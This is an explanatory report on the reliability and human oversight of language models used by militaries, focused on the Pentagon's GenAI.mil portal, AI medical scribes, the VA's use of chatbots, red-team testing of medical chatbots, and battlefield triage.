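# Language models in military cyber-defence, health care and logistics: reliability and human oversight

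## What is decision-support AI, and where do armed forces use it?

Decision-support software informs, drafts or recommends while a person keeps the authority to decide. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to the 1970s in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of the kinds of AI that militaries use or may soon use. Designers at that time relied heavily on decision trees, which are long chains of if-then questions. Machine learning later replaced much of this handwritten logic. Developers train a program on large amounts of data, and the program extracts patterns that nobody wrote down. The newest component is the large language model (language model for short), the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It predicts text, and developers use that ability to answer questions, summarise, draft and plan.

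Armed forces now use language models in computer network defence, health care, and logistics (supply and transport), where the software does not fire weapons. Because a person is supposed to make the decisions, governments' rules for weapons mostly do not apply to these tools. Errors by the tools can still hurt people, for example if a patient's record contains a wrong entry or a convoy sets out without enough fuel.

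### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely is this one to come next? After "the convoy needs 4,000 litres of", it might assign 60 per cent to "diesel", 25 to "fuel", 10 to "water", and spread the rest over many thousands of others (the numbers are invented). The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A page of output takes several hundred rounds of this. In symbols, the probability of a passage made of tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$ is the product of the separate predictions, where the bar means "given":

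$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a large body of text, compare each prediction with the token that followed, and adjust billions of internal numbers to make the right token slightly more probable. Further training, on sample answers and on people's ratings of answers, turns the text predictor into an assistant that responds to requests.

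In its basic form, a language model generates text without checking whether it is true. It can invent a stock number that looks like a real one, and it still writes fluently where its training text offers little guidance. Fluent output that is false, or that has no basis in the material the user supplied, is usually called hallucination. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) noted that experts were still arguing over whether the problem is fixable or inherent in the technology. The US Marine Corps had already told its people in autumn 2024 to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

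A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because many systems choose at random among the likelier tokens and suppliers change the models behind a product. Johansson and Riihonen (2025) give an example in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, a paper for a NATO symposium. They asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarise, and when they asked again on another day, the list had grown to include field exercises and virtual-reality simulations, for no apparent reason. The two researchers, from Tampere University in Finland, considered this inconsistency a major concern for any military use. Yet Copilot did well when they asked it to summarise a handbook, a handbook passage and a mission report, and it kept the essential points through several changes of length and format. This was an informal trial on a handful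 of documents, with a model several generations old by 2026. The contrast still makes sense, because a model bases a summary on the text it is given but answers an open question from what it learned in training.

Retrieval is meant to give the model relevant text to work from when it answers a question, as it has when it summarises a document. Someone first collects documents and splits them into passages. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages that match it best, by shared words or by a numerical measure of similar meaning, and adds them to the model's input with an instruction to answer from them. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a chatbot of this type, Staff Sgt. Star, which US Army recruiters use and which draws on a curated set of approved procedures and system guidance. A recruiter can ask it which waiver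 an applicant needs.

Retrieval gives the model relevant text when the search works, but the search may return a superseded regulation or miss a paragraph that contains an exception. The documents in the library may also be wrong. The model still writes its answer token by token, so it can misstate a passage it has just received or fill a gap with material from its training. Readers can check the answer by opening links to the passages.

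An agent is a language model with tools. A program gives the model a list of permitted actions, such as querying a database, running a command or sending a message. The model outputs its chosen action in a fixed format, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the task ends or the program reaches a set limit. An agent's mistake may therefore alter a record or block an account before anyone notices it, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no such effect unless somebody acts on it.

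Longer tasks are also more likely to fail. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, a 20-step task succeeds 0.98²⁰ of the time, or about 67 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because real steps are not independent and a well-built agent can catch and repair some of its own failures. But it shows why a buyer can infer little about reliability on whole jobs from reliability on single answers.

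Testers can look for such failures before users encounter them by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. They first decide what would count as a failure, such as a dose that appears nowhere in the source record or an agent opening a file outside its permissions. Then they write inputs to provoke it, such as questions with a false premise, contradictory documents, or text that contains hidden instructions. They record which attempts succeed, the developers change the system, and the testers try again. Red-teaming is good at finding faults, but the share of attempts that succeed does not estimate the error rate in ordinary work, because testers choose hard inputs on purpose. Estimating that rate takes a representative sample of real tasks. A red team may also find nothing because it lacked time or imagination, even if the system has faults.

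### From drafting to acting

How much harm a mistake can do depends heavily on what happens to the output next. It helps to picture a ladder.

The lowest level of decision support is drafting. According to Breaking Defense, the US Army has used generative AI to turn Presidential Drawdown Orders, which release American military stocks to another country, into entries in its internal tracking system for equipment going to Ukraine. A reviewer can check these entries line by line against the original order. The ambient scribe, which records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, also works at this level.

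At a higher level, the software ranks options or recommends actions. In health care, for example, a triage tool might sort patients by urgency when care or transport is limited and propose who should go on the first helicopter. A medic can overrule it, but checking the proposal properly means assessing the patients again, which is the work the tool was meant to save. A casualty wrongly placed at the bottom of a list is also harder to notice than a wrong sentence in a note.

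At the top of the ladder, the software acts unless someone stops it, and cyber-defence is the field closest to this. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, told a conference in October 2026 that all the work of the command's agents was still "human-in-the-loop". *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reported that a governance board inside the command decides which agents may carry on with a task unsupervised. For now, soldiers watch the agents do routine tasks, and each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. "Human in the loop" could describe a soldier who approves every command before it runs or one who reads a summary at the end of the day. In the second case, the agent is near the top of the ladder. A person there has only a veto, which is useful only if he or she is watching and has time to use it.

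The rung depends on how a model is used, so the same model can be on different rungs when one officer uses it to draft a memo and the next uses it to rank suppliers. Wood and colleagues make a similar point about military AI: whether a use is permissible rarely depends on the system alone, and the context and limits of use usually matter far more.

### Language models and older predictive tools

Much of what armed forces announce as AI in these fields consists of predictive models and classifiers rather than language models. A maintenance predictor takes sensor readings and service history and returns the chance that a part will fail within a given period. An intrusion detector scores network traffic as normal or suspicious. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supports $55 billion to $60 billion of supply-chain activity a year, wants predictive analytics to predict shortages early enough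 to order more stock, its officials said in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Early warning matters because some weapon parts take two to five years to procure, produce and deliver.

These tools fail too, but their failures are easier to count than a language model's. The part either breaks or it doesn't, so after a year an analyst can tabulate the misses and false alarms. A language model returns free text, and somebody who knows the subject usually has to read it, because two correct answers may be worded very differently and a wrong answer may differ from a right one by a single digit. A good record in predicting engine failures is therefore no evidence of how well a chatbot answers questions about engines. Wood and colleagues make a similar point about criticisms, which they warn do not always transfer from one type of system to another.

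Johansson and Riihonen observed that inventory management is already a common use of AI in logistics and found it unclear whether language models add any substantial benefit. Language models would need to be connected to other tools to do more than analyse text, answer questions and write documents. In practice, designers connect a language model to a forecasting system so that staff can ask for a forecast in plain English. Errors can then occur in either the forecast or the language model's description of it.

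### Who has deployed what

Most of the public record is American. Johansson and Riihonen describe NATO's work as research. An exploratory team in its Science and Technology Organization studied how to make chatbots use military language and jargon correctly. The team had finished by January 2025, and no successor had been publicly announced. A research group, IST-207, was then still following commercial models, looking for military uses and for behaviour that would be especially unwelcome in those uses, such as hallucination or political bias. Neither group put a tool into service.

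The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) spent almost 18 months studying the technology through Task Force Lima. It cautiously approved the technology in December 2024, with extensive technical and procedural precautions. On 16 June 2025, it announced a contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) described a pilot with a $200 million ceiling to prototype ways of changing the Pentagon's administrative operations, with three aims: improving how service members and their families get health care, streamlining how staff look at programme and acquisition data, and supporting "proactive cyber defense". An official of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which awarded the contract, told Breaking Defense that the work would include prototype agents.

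The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) recorded $1,999,998 as committed at the time of award, or 1 per cent of the $200 million headline value. HigherGov, a commercial database of procurement records, still showed total obligations of about $2 million at the end of March 2026, with the end date moved to June 2027. Such databases can lag or miss amendments, but the figure suggests a small pilot with a high spending limit. The official notice also described the purpose more broadly than OpenAI did, as "warfighting and enterprise domains". The announcements named purposes but no finished product for a clinic or a network-defence team.

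GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, is far larger. It opened on 9 December 2025, and the Pentagon offered it to all its military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. The Federal Times reported that users log in with the department's identity card. The first model on the portal was Google's Gemini for Government. According to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the portal is cleared at Impact Level 5, which lets it hold controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is not for the public either. Vincent (2026) explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that this is the highest authorisation for a cloud environment holding unclassified data.

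An impact level rates how well the environment protects data, not how accurate the answers are. CDAO claimed in the same release that retrieval and a link to Google Search make outputs reliable and "dramatically" reduce the risk of hallucination, but it gave no test results. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that some service members saw the search link as a weakness, because web results could contaminate answers that should rest on official documents. That worry is reasonable, since web results have not been approved the way Staff Sgt. Star's library has.

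A model's answer can also be more sensitive than any of the data used to produce it. Garrett Lee, of the software company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical logistics example at an industry event that MeriTalk covered. In his example, a model is allowed to read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. If a user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the model can assemble an assessment of the force's weak points that no single document contained.

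ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government joined the portal on 31 August 2026, both at Impact Level 5. A dispute with the developer Anthropic had kept its model, Claude, off the portal. The Department of War listed planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for ChatGPT Mil, and its separate release on Grok mentioned supply-chain management. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), described similar uses, such as policy summaries, contracting drafts and compliance checklists. The portal's own publicity therefore names logistics but not health care or cyber-defence, though medics and network defenders can also use the portal.

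CDAO has also moved older software onto GenAI.mil. CDAO (2026) announced that GAMECHANGER, a policy search tool covering more than 50,000 defence documents, would move there on 26 June 2026. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defence, said on 22 September 2026 that the Pentagon would extend the newest models to its secret and top-secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

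### What the user counts show

The cumulative number of GenAI.mil users grew quickly and then levelled off. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) reported more than a million unique users by 9 February, two months after the platform opened. CDAO gave over 1.6 million on 23 June, and Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) put the total at almost 1.7 million on 2 July. At the end of August the Department of War reported over 1.7 million users out of a workforce of more than 3 million, and Mazol repeated 1.7 million in September. He also gave a more useful figure at the conference that Harper covered, where he said about half a million people seemed to be using generative AI pretty much every day.

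Other published figures conflict with Mazol's. In *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, Constantin (2026) reported 1.5 million "daily users" in June, three times Mazol's later estimate, probably mistaking a cumulative count for a daily one. On 23 September 2026, the day after Mazol spoke, the head of CDAO, Cameron Stanley, said that up to 2 million people a week were using the platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Graham (2026) also reported the claim, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A weekly total cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the system, so either about 300,000 people joined within about a day or the two officials were counting different things. Until the Pentagon publishes a definition, it is safer to assume that 1.7 million people have tried the platform and half a million use it regularly.

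Counts of agents are even less precise. CDAO reported "hundreds of thousands" in June, and two weeks later Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported more than 100,000. Neither number separates agents that take actions in other systems from saved instructions for a chatbot, which is the difference that matters for oversight.

Some of the growth reflects an order from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. When the portal opened, he wrote to the workforce that he expected every member to log in, learn it and work it into their routines at once. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article by Lopez for the Pentagon's news service, quotes the letter. A person who logged in once to comply and a planner who uses the tool all day each count as one unique user.

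The totals also don't show what kind of work people use the portal for. BGR described early users who liked it for memos, slides and award packages, and others who doubted that it could do much beyond office tasks. No public breakdown shows how many of the 1.7 million users are logisticians, clinicians or network defenders, or on which rung of the ladder they use it.

The user count also doesn't measure how often the answers are wrong. Officials more often cite time savings, such as a cyber agent built with the 101st Airborne Division that cut a job from 100 hours to 15. But those savings are a benefit only if the work was right and checking it didn't later take someone else as many hours as were saved.

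## How reliable are AI-written clinical notes and medical chatbots?

The Pentagon has published no error rate for the ambient scribe that now drafts notes in its hospitals, or for any medical chatbot. Most public evidence on how accurate these tools are comes from civilian clinics and from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former service members. VA researchers have tested scribes on simulated appointments, and the VA's inspector general has examined how staff use general chatbots for clinical work.

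### From speech to permanent record

The Defense Health Agency, which runs American military hospitals and clinics, calls its AI scribe the Clinical AI Agent. DVIDS, the US military's media service, described the procedure in July 2026. With the patient's spoken consent, the clinician starts a recording and then holds the appointment without typing. The clinician can pause the recording at any time and can go back to add laboratory results. The software drafts a note, which the clinician must review and sign. The note then joins the patient's permanent electronic record, which goes with service members to VA when they leave the forces.

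Scribes generally use speech-recognition software to turn the recording into a transcript, then a language model to turn the transcript into a draft note.

Transcription errors happen in the first step. In two invented examples, "fifteen milligrams" becomes "fifty", and "no chest pain" loses its "no". Noise, masks and people talking over one another make these errors more likely. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of civilian research, reports that speakers from underrepresented groups face a particular risk of them. The language model then turns the faulty transcript into fluent sentences, so the draft gives the clinician no sign of the error.

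A scribe also misses what nobody says aloud. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner that notes tend to under-report physical findings that a clinician notices but does not mention, and concerns that a patient raises in passing. For example, a doctor who presses on a patient's abdomen and finds nothing wrong may move on without saying so, and the note may then omit the finding.

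AI scribes also introduce errors when they draft notes. Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues tested two scribes at VA's simulation centre in February 2025 (*Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, 2026). Sixteen specialists saw actors playing patients, and both products recorded every appointment. The specialists found invented examination findings and unattributed statements in the drafts. Attribution matters if, for example, a wife reports that her husband drinks heavily and he denies it. One draft listed a patient's allergies as "none" although nobody had asked about them. Another put a 2017 event 12 years in the past.

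Some faults were subtler. A neurologist complained that the drafts named one disease where a specialist would have listed several possibilities. A cardiologist had asked a full set of questions about drug use, but the note omitted them, so a later reader might assume nobody had asked.

Clinicians are supposed to correct these errors when they review the note, before it becomes permanent. They can at least see an invented finding on the page. Topaz considers omissions by far the most common error, and harder to spot because the rest of the note still reads coherently. If the clinician misses an error, there may be no recording left to check the note against. Elizabeth Berbano, a physician at Walter Reed, the military hospital near Washington, tells patients that she will edit the note and that the recording will be deleted, according to a Defense Health Agency article on the scribe's early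 users.

An error in a military medical record can affect more than treatment, because doctors and commanders also use the record to decide whether someone is fit for duty or can deploy, and VA later uses it to decide on disability benefits. If an AI-drafted note records a soldier's knee pain but omits her statement that it began after a parachute landing, her treatment may be the same, but ten years later she may need that detail to show that the injury dates from her service. An invented entry, such as a history of fainting, could ground a pilot until somebody disproves it.

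A civilian study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), which the VA Office of Inspector General cited in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), found a hallucination rate of 1.5 per cent. Of those hallucinations, 44 per cent were major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The model also left out 3.5 per cent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 per cent of those omissions were major. Omissions were more than twice as common as hallucinations, but multiplying the figures gives similar rates of major errors, about 0.7 per cent for hallucinations and 0.6 per cent for omissions.

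These rates sound low, but a note has many sentences. If the hallucination rate also counts sentences, and errors fall independently, the chance that a 50-sentence note contains at least one major hallucination is

$$1 - (1 - 0.015 \times 0.44)^{50} \approx 0.28$$

or more than one note in four. Real errors probably cluster in difficult appointments, which would make the share of affected notes smaller. The inspectors also noted that the wording of the instructions given to the model strongly affects how many errors it makes, so the figures describe one set-up and cannot simply be carried over to the Pentagon's scribe.

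### The Defense Health Agency's trial and rollout

The agency tried its scribe from 31 October to 11 December 2025 at four facilities: Madigan Army Medical Center in Washington state, the naval medical centres at Camp Lejeune and Portsmouth, and Wilford Hall, an outpatient surgical centre in San Antonio. It offered the tool to about 400 doctors and other clinicians. A phased rollout began in February 2026. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Rolls Out AI Medical Scribe in Clinical Care* later reported that the tool was available at military treatment facilities worldwide. Colonel Tara Conner, the agency's chief health informatics officer, said the agency was working on local implementation and on getting more clinicians to use it.

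The agency called the trial a success, but the public accounts contain few measurements. They include the dates, the sites and the number of providers who could have used the scribe. They omit how many providers used it, how many notes it drafted, how much clinicians changed, and how many errors remained after clinicians signed the notes. Saniah Fatemi, who managed the rollout, said that providers completed notes in significantly less time, but she gave no figure.

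The remaining evidence is testimony, most of it enthusiastic. Colonel Stephen Edstrom, a psychiatrist at Wilford Hall, told DVIDS (2026) that the notes for a new patient used to take him 30 to 45 minutes and now take five to ten. Lieutenant Colonel Peter Easter, a paediatrician at the same centre, said, in the reporter's paraphrase, that the scribe may not always reduce documentation time but makes the notes better and more complete.

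Both could be right, because their work differs. A psychiatrist's first appointment is mostly conversation, which suits a tool that works from speech. In a paediatric appointment, a parent may do much of the talking while the doctor examines the child. The emergency-medicine review offers some support from civilian hospitals, citing a comparison by Morey and colleagues of an AI scribe with human scribes over 710 emergency visits. The AI's notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. Physicians using the AI also typed more text into the notes themselves and spent longer in the notes section of the record system.

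The agency published comments from the top three users among 228 providers at Walter Reed. People who use a tool most are likely to be the ones it suits best, so their comments are weak evidence about the other 225. Berbano put the scribe's accuracy at about 90 per cent and said she adjusts only minor things. Another physician estimated a 60 per cent improvement in his note-taking, without saying what he had compared. The third, a psychiatric nurse practitioner, said the system occasionally produces no note. This is a nuisance but fairly safe, because the clinician can see that the note is missing and write one.

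Civilian studies suggest that the average time saving is smaller than Edstrom's. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) reported that new evidence showed relatively modest gains for primary care doctors. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, some clinicians reported that editing and proofreading the drafts used up the time they had saved.

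Patients in the military trial liked that their doctors looked at them instead of at a screen, and several doctors said they listened better. These are benefits even if the scribe saves no time, but they don't show that the notes are accurate. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from a coalition that writes guidance on AI in health care, treats clinician satisfaction as one measure and accuracy and safety as separate requirements. The Defense Health Agency has said it will survey providers' satisfaction and wellbeing at several points in the rollout, but it has not announced a plan to compare signed notes with what people said in the room.

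### Scribes against clinicians

The Veterans Health Administration, VA's health service, has done more testing in public. Ashok Reddy, a primary care physician at VA in Seattle, and his colleagues published a comparison of AI scribes and clinicians in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They recorded five simulated primary care visits, with trained actors as patients, and gave the recordings to 11 commercial scribes. Eighteen clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from the same recordings, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing which came from software. NEJM Clinician reports that each case had three human notes and six raters.

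The raters used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which awards up to five marks for each of ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and freedom from hallucination. The maximum is 50. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* gave the scores for three of the cases:

| Case | Sound conditions | Clinicians | Scribes | Gap |
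|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | No accent, noise or mask reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |

In the other two cases, a pharmacy consultation and a new diagnosis of diabetes, at least one speaker had an accent. The clinicians also scored higher in these cases, but the differences were not statistically significant.

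With background noise, the scribes averaged about two marks out of five on each quality. The study had only one noisy case, and no published account mentions a quiet recording of the same visit, so nobody can say exactly how much of the 23.5-point gap was due to noise. Melillo (2026), who covered the conference where Reddy presented the results, described this case as having both noise and masks, whereas the other accounts describe the two separately. Noise is still the most likely explanation for most of the gap. The clinicians scored higher on this recording than on the other two, so people could evidently make out what was said.

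This is the most important number in the study for the armed forces, because the Defense Health Agency's scribe is cleared for emergency rooms and hospital wards as well as quiet consulting rooms. An aid station near the fighting would be louder still. Better microphones or noise filtering might fix part of the problem. The agency has not published how its scribe performs in noise.

The study scored unedited drafts, but VA and the Pentagon both require a clinician to correct the draft before signing, and the corrected notes may well have scored higher. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited note that enters the chart. The visits were also simulated, so the human note-takers did not have the next patient waiting, as they would in a real clinic, and their notes were probably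 better than everyday ones.

Contracts also prevented Reddy and his colleagues from interpreting the results for individual vendors. An average over 11 products can hide both a good one and a useless one. Anderson's own 2025 study of five scribes found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, and she described quality as quite variable across vendors. The Pentagon and VA manage their scribe vendors separately, so it is unclear whether the military's product was among the 11. Reddy's results do show that a buyer can't assume a scribe on the market writes notes as good as a clinician's.

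Brunner and colleagues found that two AI scribes got broadly similar scores, averaging 38.3 and 33.1 out of 50, with an overall mean of 36.2. The notes scored lowest on thoroughness. The researchers designed the study as a stress test, with translators, relatives and noisy interruptions in some scenarios, so the scores probably understate performance in an ordinary appointment. They had no human-written notes for comparison.

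A civilian trial, by contrast, favoured the AI scribe. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI-written notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, and clinicians' notes for the same appointments averaged 34.6. The scribe's advantage was mainly in thoroughness and organisation, which were among the scribes' weakest qualities in Reddy's study. It was slightly less accurate than the clinicians, scoring 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. The comparison covered only 18 pairs of notes, too few for a firm conclusion. But it used clinicians' existing notes from an outpatient clinic, which may be terser than notes volunteers write for a study, and that would explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. In a quiet room, a good scribe may well produce a note as good as the one a busy doctor would have written. The evidence against scribes is strongest where the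 sound is poor.

Reddy recommended evaluating scribes before, during and after their introduction. The rollout in military hospitals has already begun, but the agency could still evaluate the scribes during and after it. It would need to keep a sample of recordings, with the patients' consent, and have independent clinicians compare them with the signed notes.

### The Pentagon's test of medical chatbots

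Raters can check an AI scribe's draft against the conversation it is based on. A chatbot that gives medical advice can be asked anything, so testers have to choose which questions to ask. Robustness tests, which check whether performance holds up when the input is awkward or unusual, are especially important for such a chatbot. The Pentagon's main public attempt at such testing was a red-team exercise in autumn 2024.

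Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI, tested language models for the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) and the military health system. The Defense Health Agency's review of 2024 confirmed that more than 200 clinicians and health-care analysts took part and compared three popular models. They tested the models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical adviser. DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'* reports that the testers were volunteers and worked with fictional cases, so no patient's data was at risk. They recorded more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases.

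A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases were related to demographics. Testers usually look for this kind of bias by changing one detail of a case. For example, they might describe the same chest pain in a man of 45 and a woman of 45, and check whether the model recommends the same urgency. Clinicians need to judge the answers because some differences are medically justified. The organisers have not published which groups the bias affected, how large it was, or whether it appeared in the summaries, the advice or both.

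They also never published how serious the findings were, how the three models compared, or which models were tested. The spokesperson said they had masked the models' identities to prevent bias during the evaluation. That is a good reason to hide the names from testers, but it doesn't explain why the names stayed secret afterwards.

The 800 findings cannot be converted into an error rate because nobody has said how many exchanges they came from. The rate would be 10 per cent if there were 8,000 exchanges, but 1 per cent if there were 80,000. The total may also include the same fault more than once if several testers found it, and it gives a clumsy phrase the same weight as a dangerous dose.

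As with any red-team exercise, a failure rate would also reflect how hard the testers tried to cause failures. In another exercise Humane Intelligence ran that autumn, participants tried to produce as many rule-breaking outputs as possible (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). The medical testers were told to simulate realistic situations, such as summarising a patient's record, so their inputs may have been closer to everyday work, but they were still looking for faults.

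The follow-up that the Pentagon promised could have supplied better numbers. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reprinted the Pentagon's release, which said that the exercise would lead to benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with agreed ways of scoring the answers. If every model gets the same cases, buyers can calculate failure rates and compare this year's model with last year's. That comparison matters because the three models of 2024 are now two years old, and their successors may have lost some of the faults and gained others. CDAO also told DefenseScoop that it was producing a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run similar exercises.

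No public copy of the benchmark or the playbook is known, and CDAO's *AI Assurance* page read only "Coming Soon" in August 2026. This is weak evidence that CDAO never produced them, since it may have circulated both internally. It also has a good reason to keep a benchmark private, because developers could train their models on published questions. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* announced a public toolkit for managing the risks of generative AI in December 2024, before CDAO promised the playbook. The Pentagon also hasn't published a summary of the results by severity and type of use, which wouldn't reveal any test questions.

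### General chatbots in VA clinics

Many clinicians can get AI-written notes from a general chatbot provided by their employer, without a specialised medical product. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) offers its staff two such chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. A doctor can paste in clinical information, ask for a summary or a note, and copy the result into the patient's record.

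In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General first warned, in a preliminary memorandum titled *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. In response, a VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care (*VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*).

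The full report followed in June. The inspectors could not tell how widely clinicians used the chatbots, because VA had no means of measuring it. They found an application in which staff shared prompts, the instructions that users type into a chatbot. It held 135 prompts, of which 79 were clinical (56 for writing notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes). VA neither selected nor tested the prompts. One of VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the two chatbots were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

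VA was meanwhile piloting an ambient scribe under much stricter rules. It had classed the scribe as "high-impact", a federal category that triggers extra safeguards, and so required testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training and additional human oversight. It had not classed the chatbots as high-impact, although most of the clinical prompts asked them for similar notes. Doctors who drafted notes with Copilot were therefore using untested prompts.

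VA's AI leaders defended the difference by comparing the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors rightly rejected the comparison. A search engine links to existing pages whose origins the reader can judge, whereas a chatbot combines its sources into new text, which may contain a statement that none of them supports. The leaders also cited the need for speed. Federal policy directed agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, and one leader described the guidance as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level", which in practice meant the individual user. But the same policy required safeguards proportionate to the risk.

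The VA official who replied to Nextgov also relied on the individual user. VA did not label AI-written text in patients' records, so it had no way of finding out whether clinicians make every decision and correct most bad drafts, though both may be true. If a model turned out to drop allergies from its summaries, nobody could search for the affected notes.

The inspectors did not test the accuracy of either chatbot, and they found no case of a patient harmed by one. They searched the system in which staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is poor evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and a safety manager might record a wrong dose without knowing that a chatbot had written it.

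The inspectors had themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They gave it structured prompts that colleagues had reviewed, then checked the output against the sources. They objected that the clinics lacked such controls.

In response to the June report, VA's health service agreed in principle to define which clinical uses of chatbots are permissible. It fully accepted recommendations to consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chatbots and to bring AI into its existing patient-safety programmes. It promised guidance on performance checks before deployment, continued monitoring and penalties for misuse. The target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, so clinicians may continue using the chatbots without the complete new rules for more than a year after the first warning.

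The findings do not cover GenAI.mil, which is available to military clinicians much as Copilot is to VA clinicians, but one finding also applies to military hospitals. VA shares its error-reporting system with the Defense Health Agency, and at the time of the review the reporting form did not list AI as a cause. A military doctor who found a dangerous error in an AI-written note had to report it under another heading. VA's patient-safety centre asked the agency in 2025 to add AI to the list, but the agency had made no formal decision when the inspectors began asking questions. After the January memorandum, the centre said it would work with the agency to include an AI category in a forthcoming update.

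## Can a language model help to sort the wounded and the sick?

A doctor can correct a bad note the next day, but a patient ranked too low in triage may get much worse before anyone looks again.

A language model could help with three different sorting jobs. A sailor with a bad headache might ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor. A clinic with 60 requests and 20 appointments might have software rank the requests. A medic with a dozen wounded and four places on a helicopter might ask a model who should go.

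A different person supplies the information in each case. The sailor has to describe his own symptoms and may not know which ones matter. At the clinic, a nurse can ask follow-up questions. The medic has to collect the facts by hand, possibly in the dark and under fire, while trying to stop the bleeding. A language model's good result in one of these cases is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do in the other two.

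### Battlefield categories and priorities

Systems for sorting many casualties at once commonly use four categories. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), which tested models on an imaginary bombing at a football stadium, included typical definitions in its instructions. Immediate casualties need attention within an hour to survive, for example because they cannot breathe properly. Delayed casualties have serious injuries but are unlikely to get much worse for several hours. Minor casualties should stay stable for days. Expectant casualties will probably die, given their injuries, the care available, or both. American forces use much the same categories but call the minor one "minimal".

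Whether a casualty is classed as expectant depends on the care available. The same burns could put a man in the immediate category at a city hospital and in the expectant category at an aid station with two medics and no surgeon. His category could change again when a helicopter lands. A model given only a description of his injuries can't classify him correctly.

Military priorities also differ from civilian ones because the fighting may still be going on. A medic has to weigh the risk of crawling to a casualty under fire, because a medic who is killed cannot treat the other wounded. A commander may want a lightly wounded machine-gunner bandaged first so that he can go back to protecting everyone else. The First Geneva Convention limits this reasoning by allowing only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. That leaves little room for putting the gunner first and plainly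 forbids putting a lightly wounded comrade ahead of a badly wounded prisoner.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent than they are. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that under-triage delays care for the sickest patients, that over-triage can overwhelm receiving hospitals, and that both lead to deaths.

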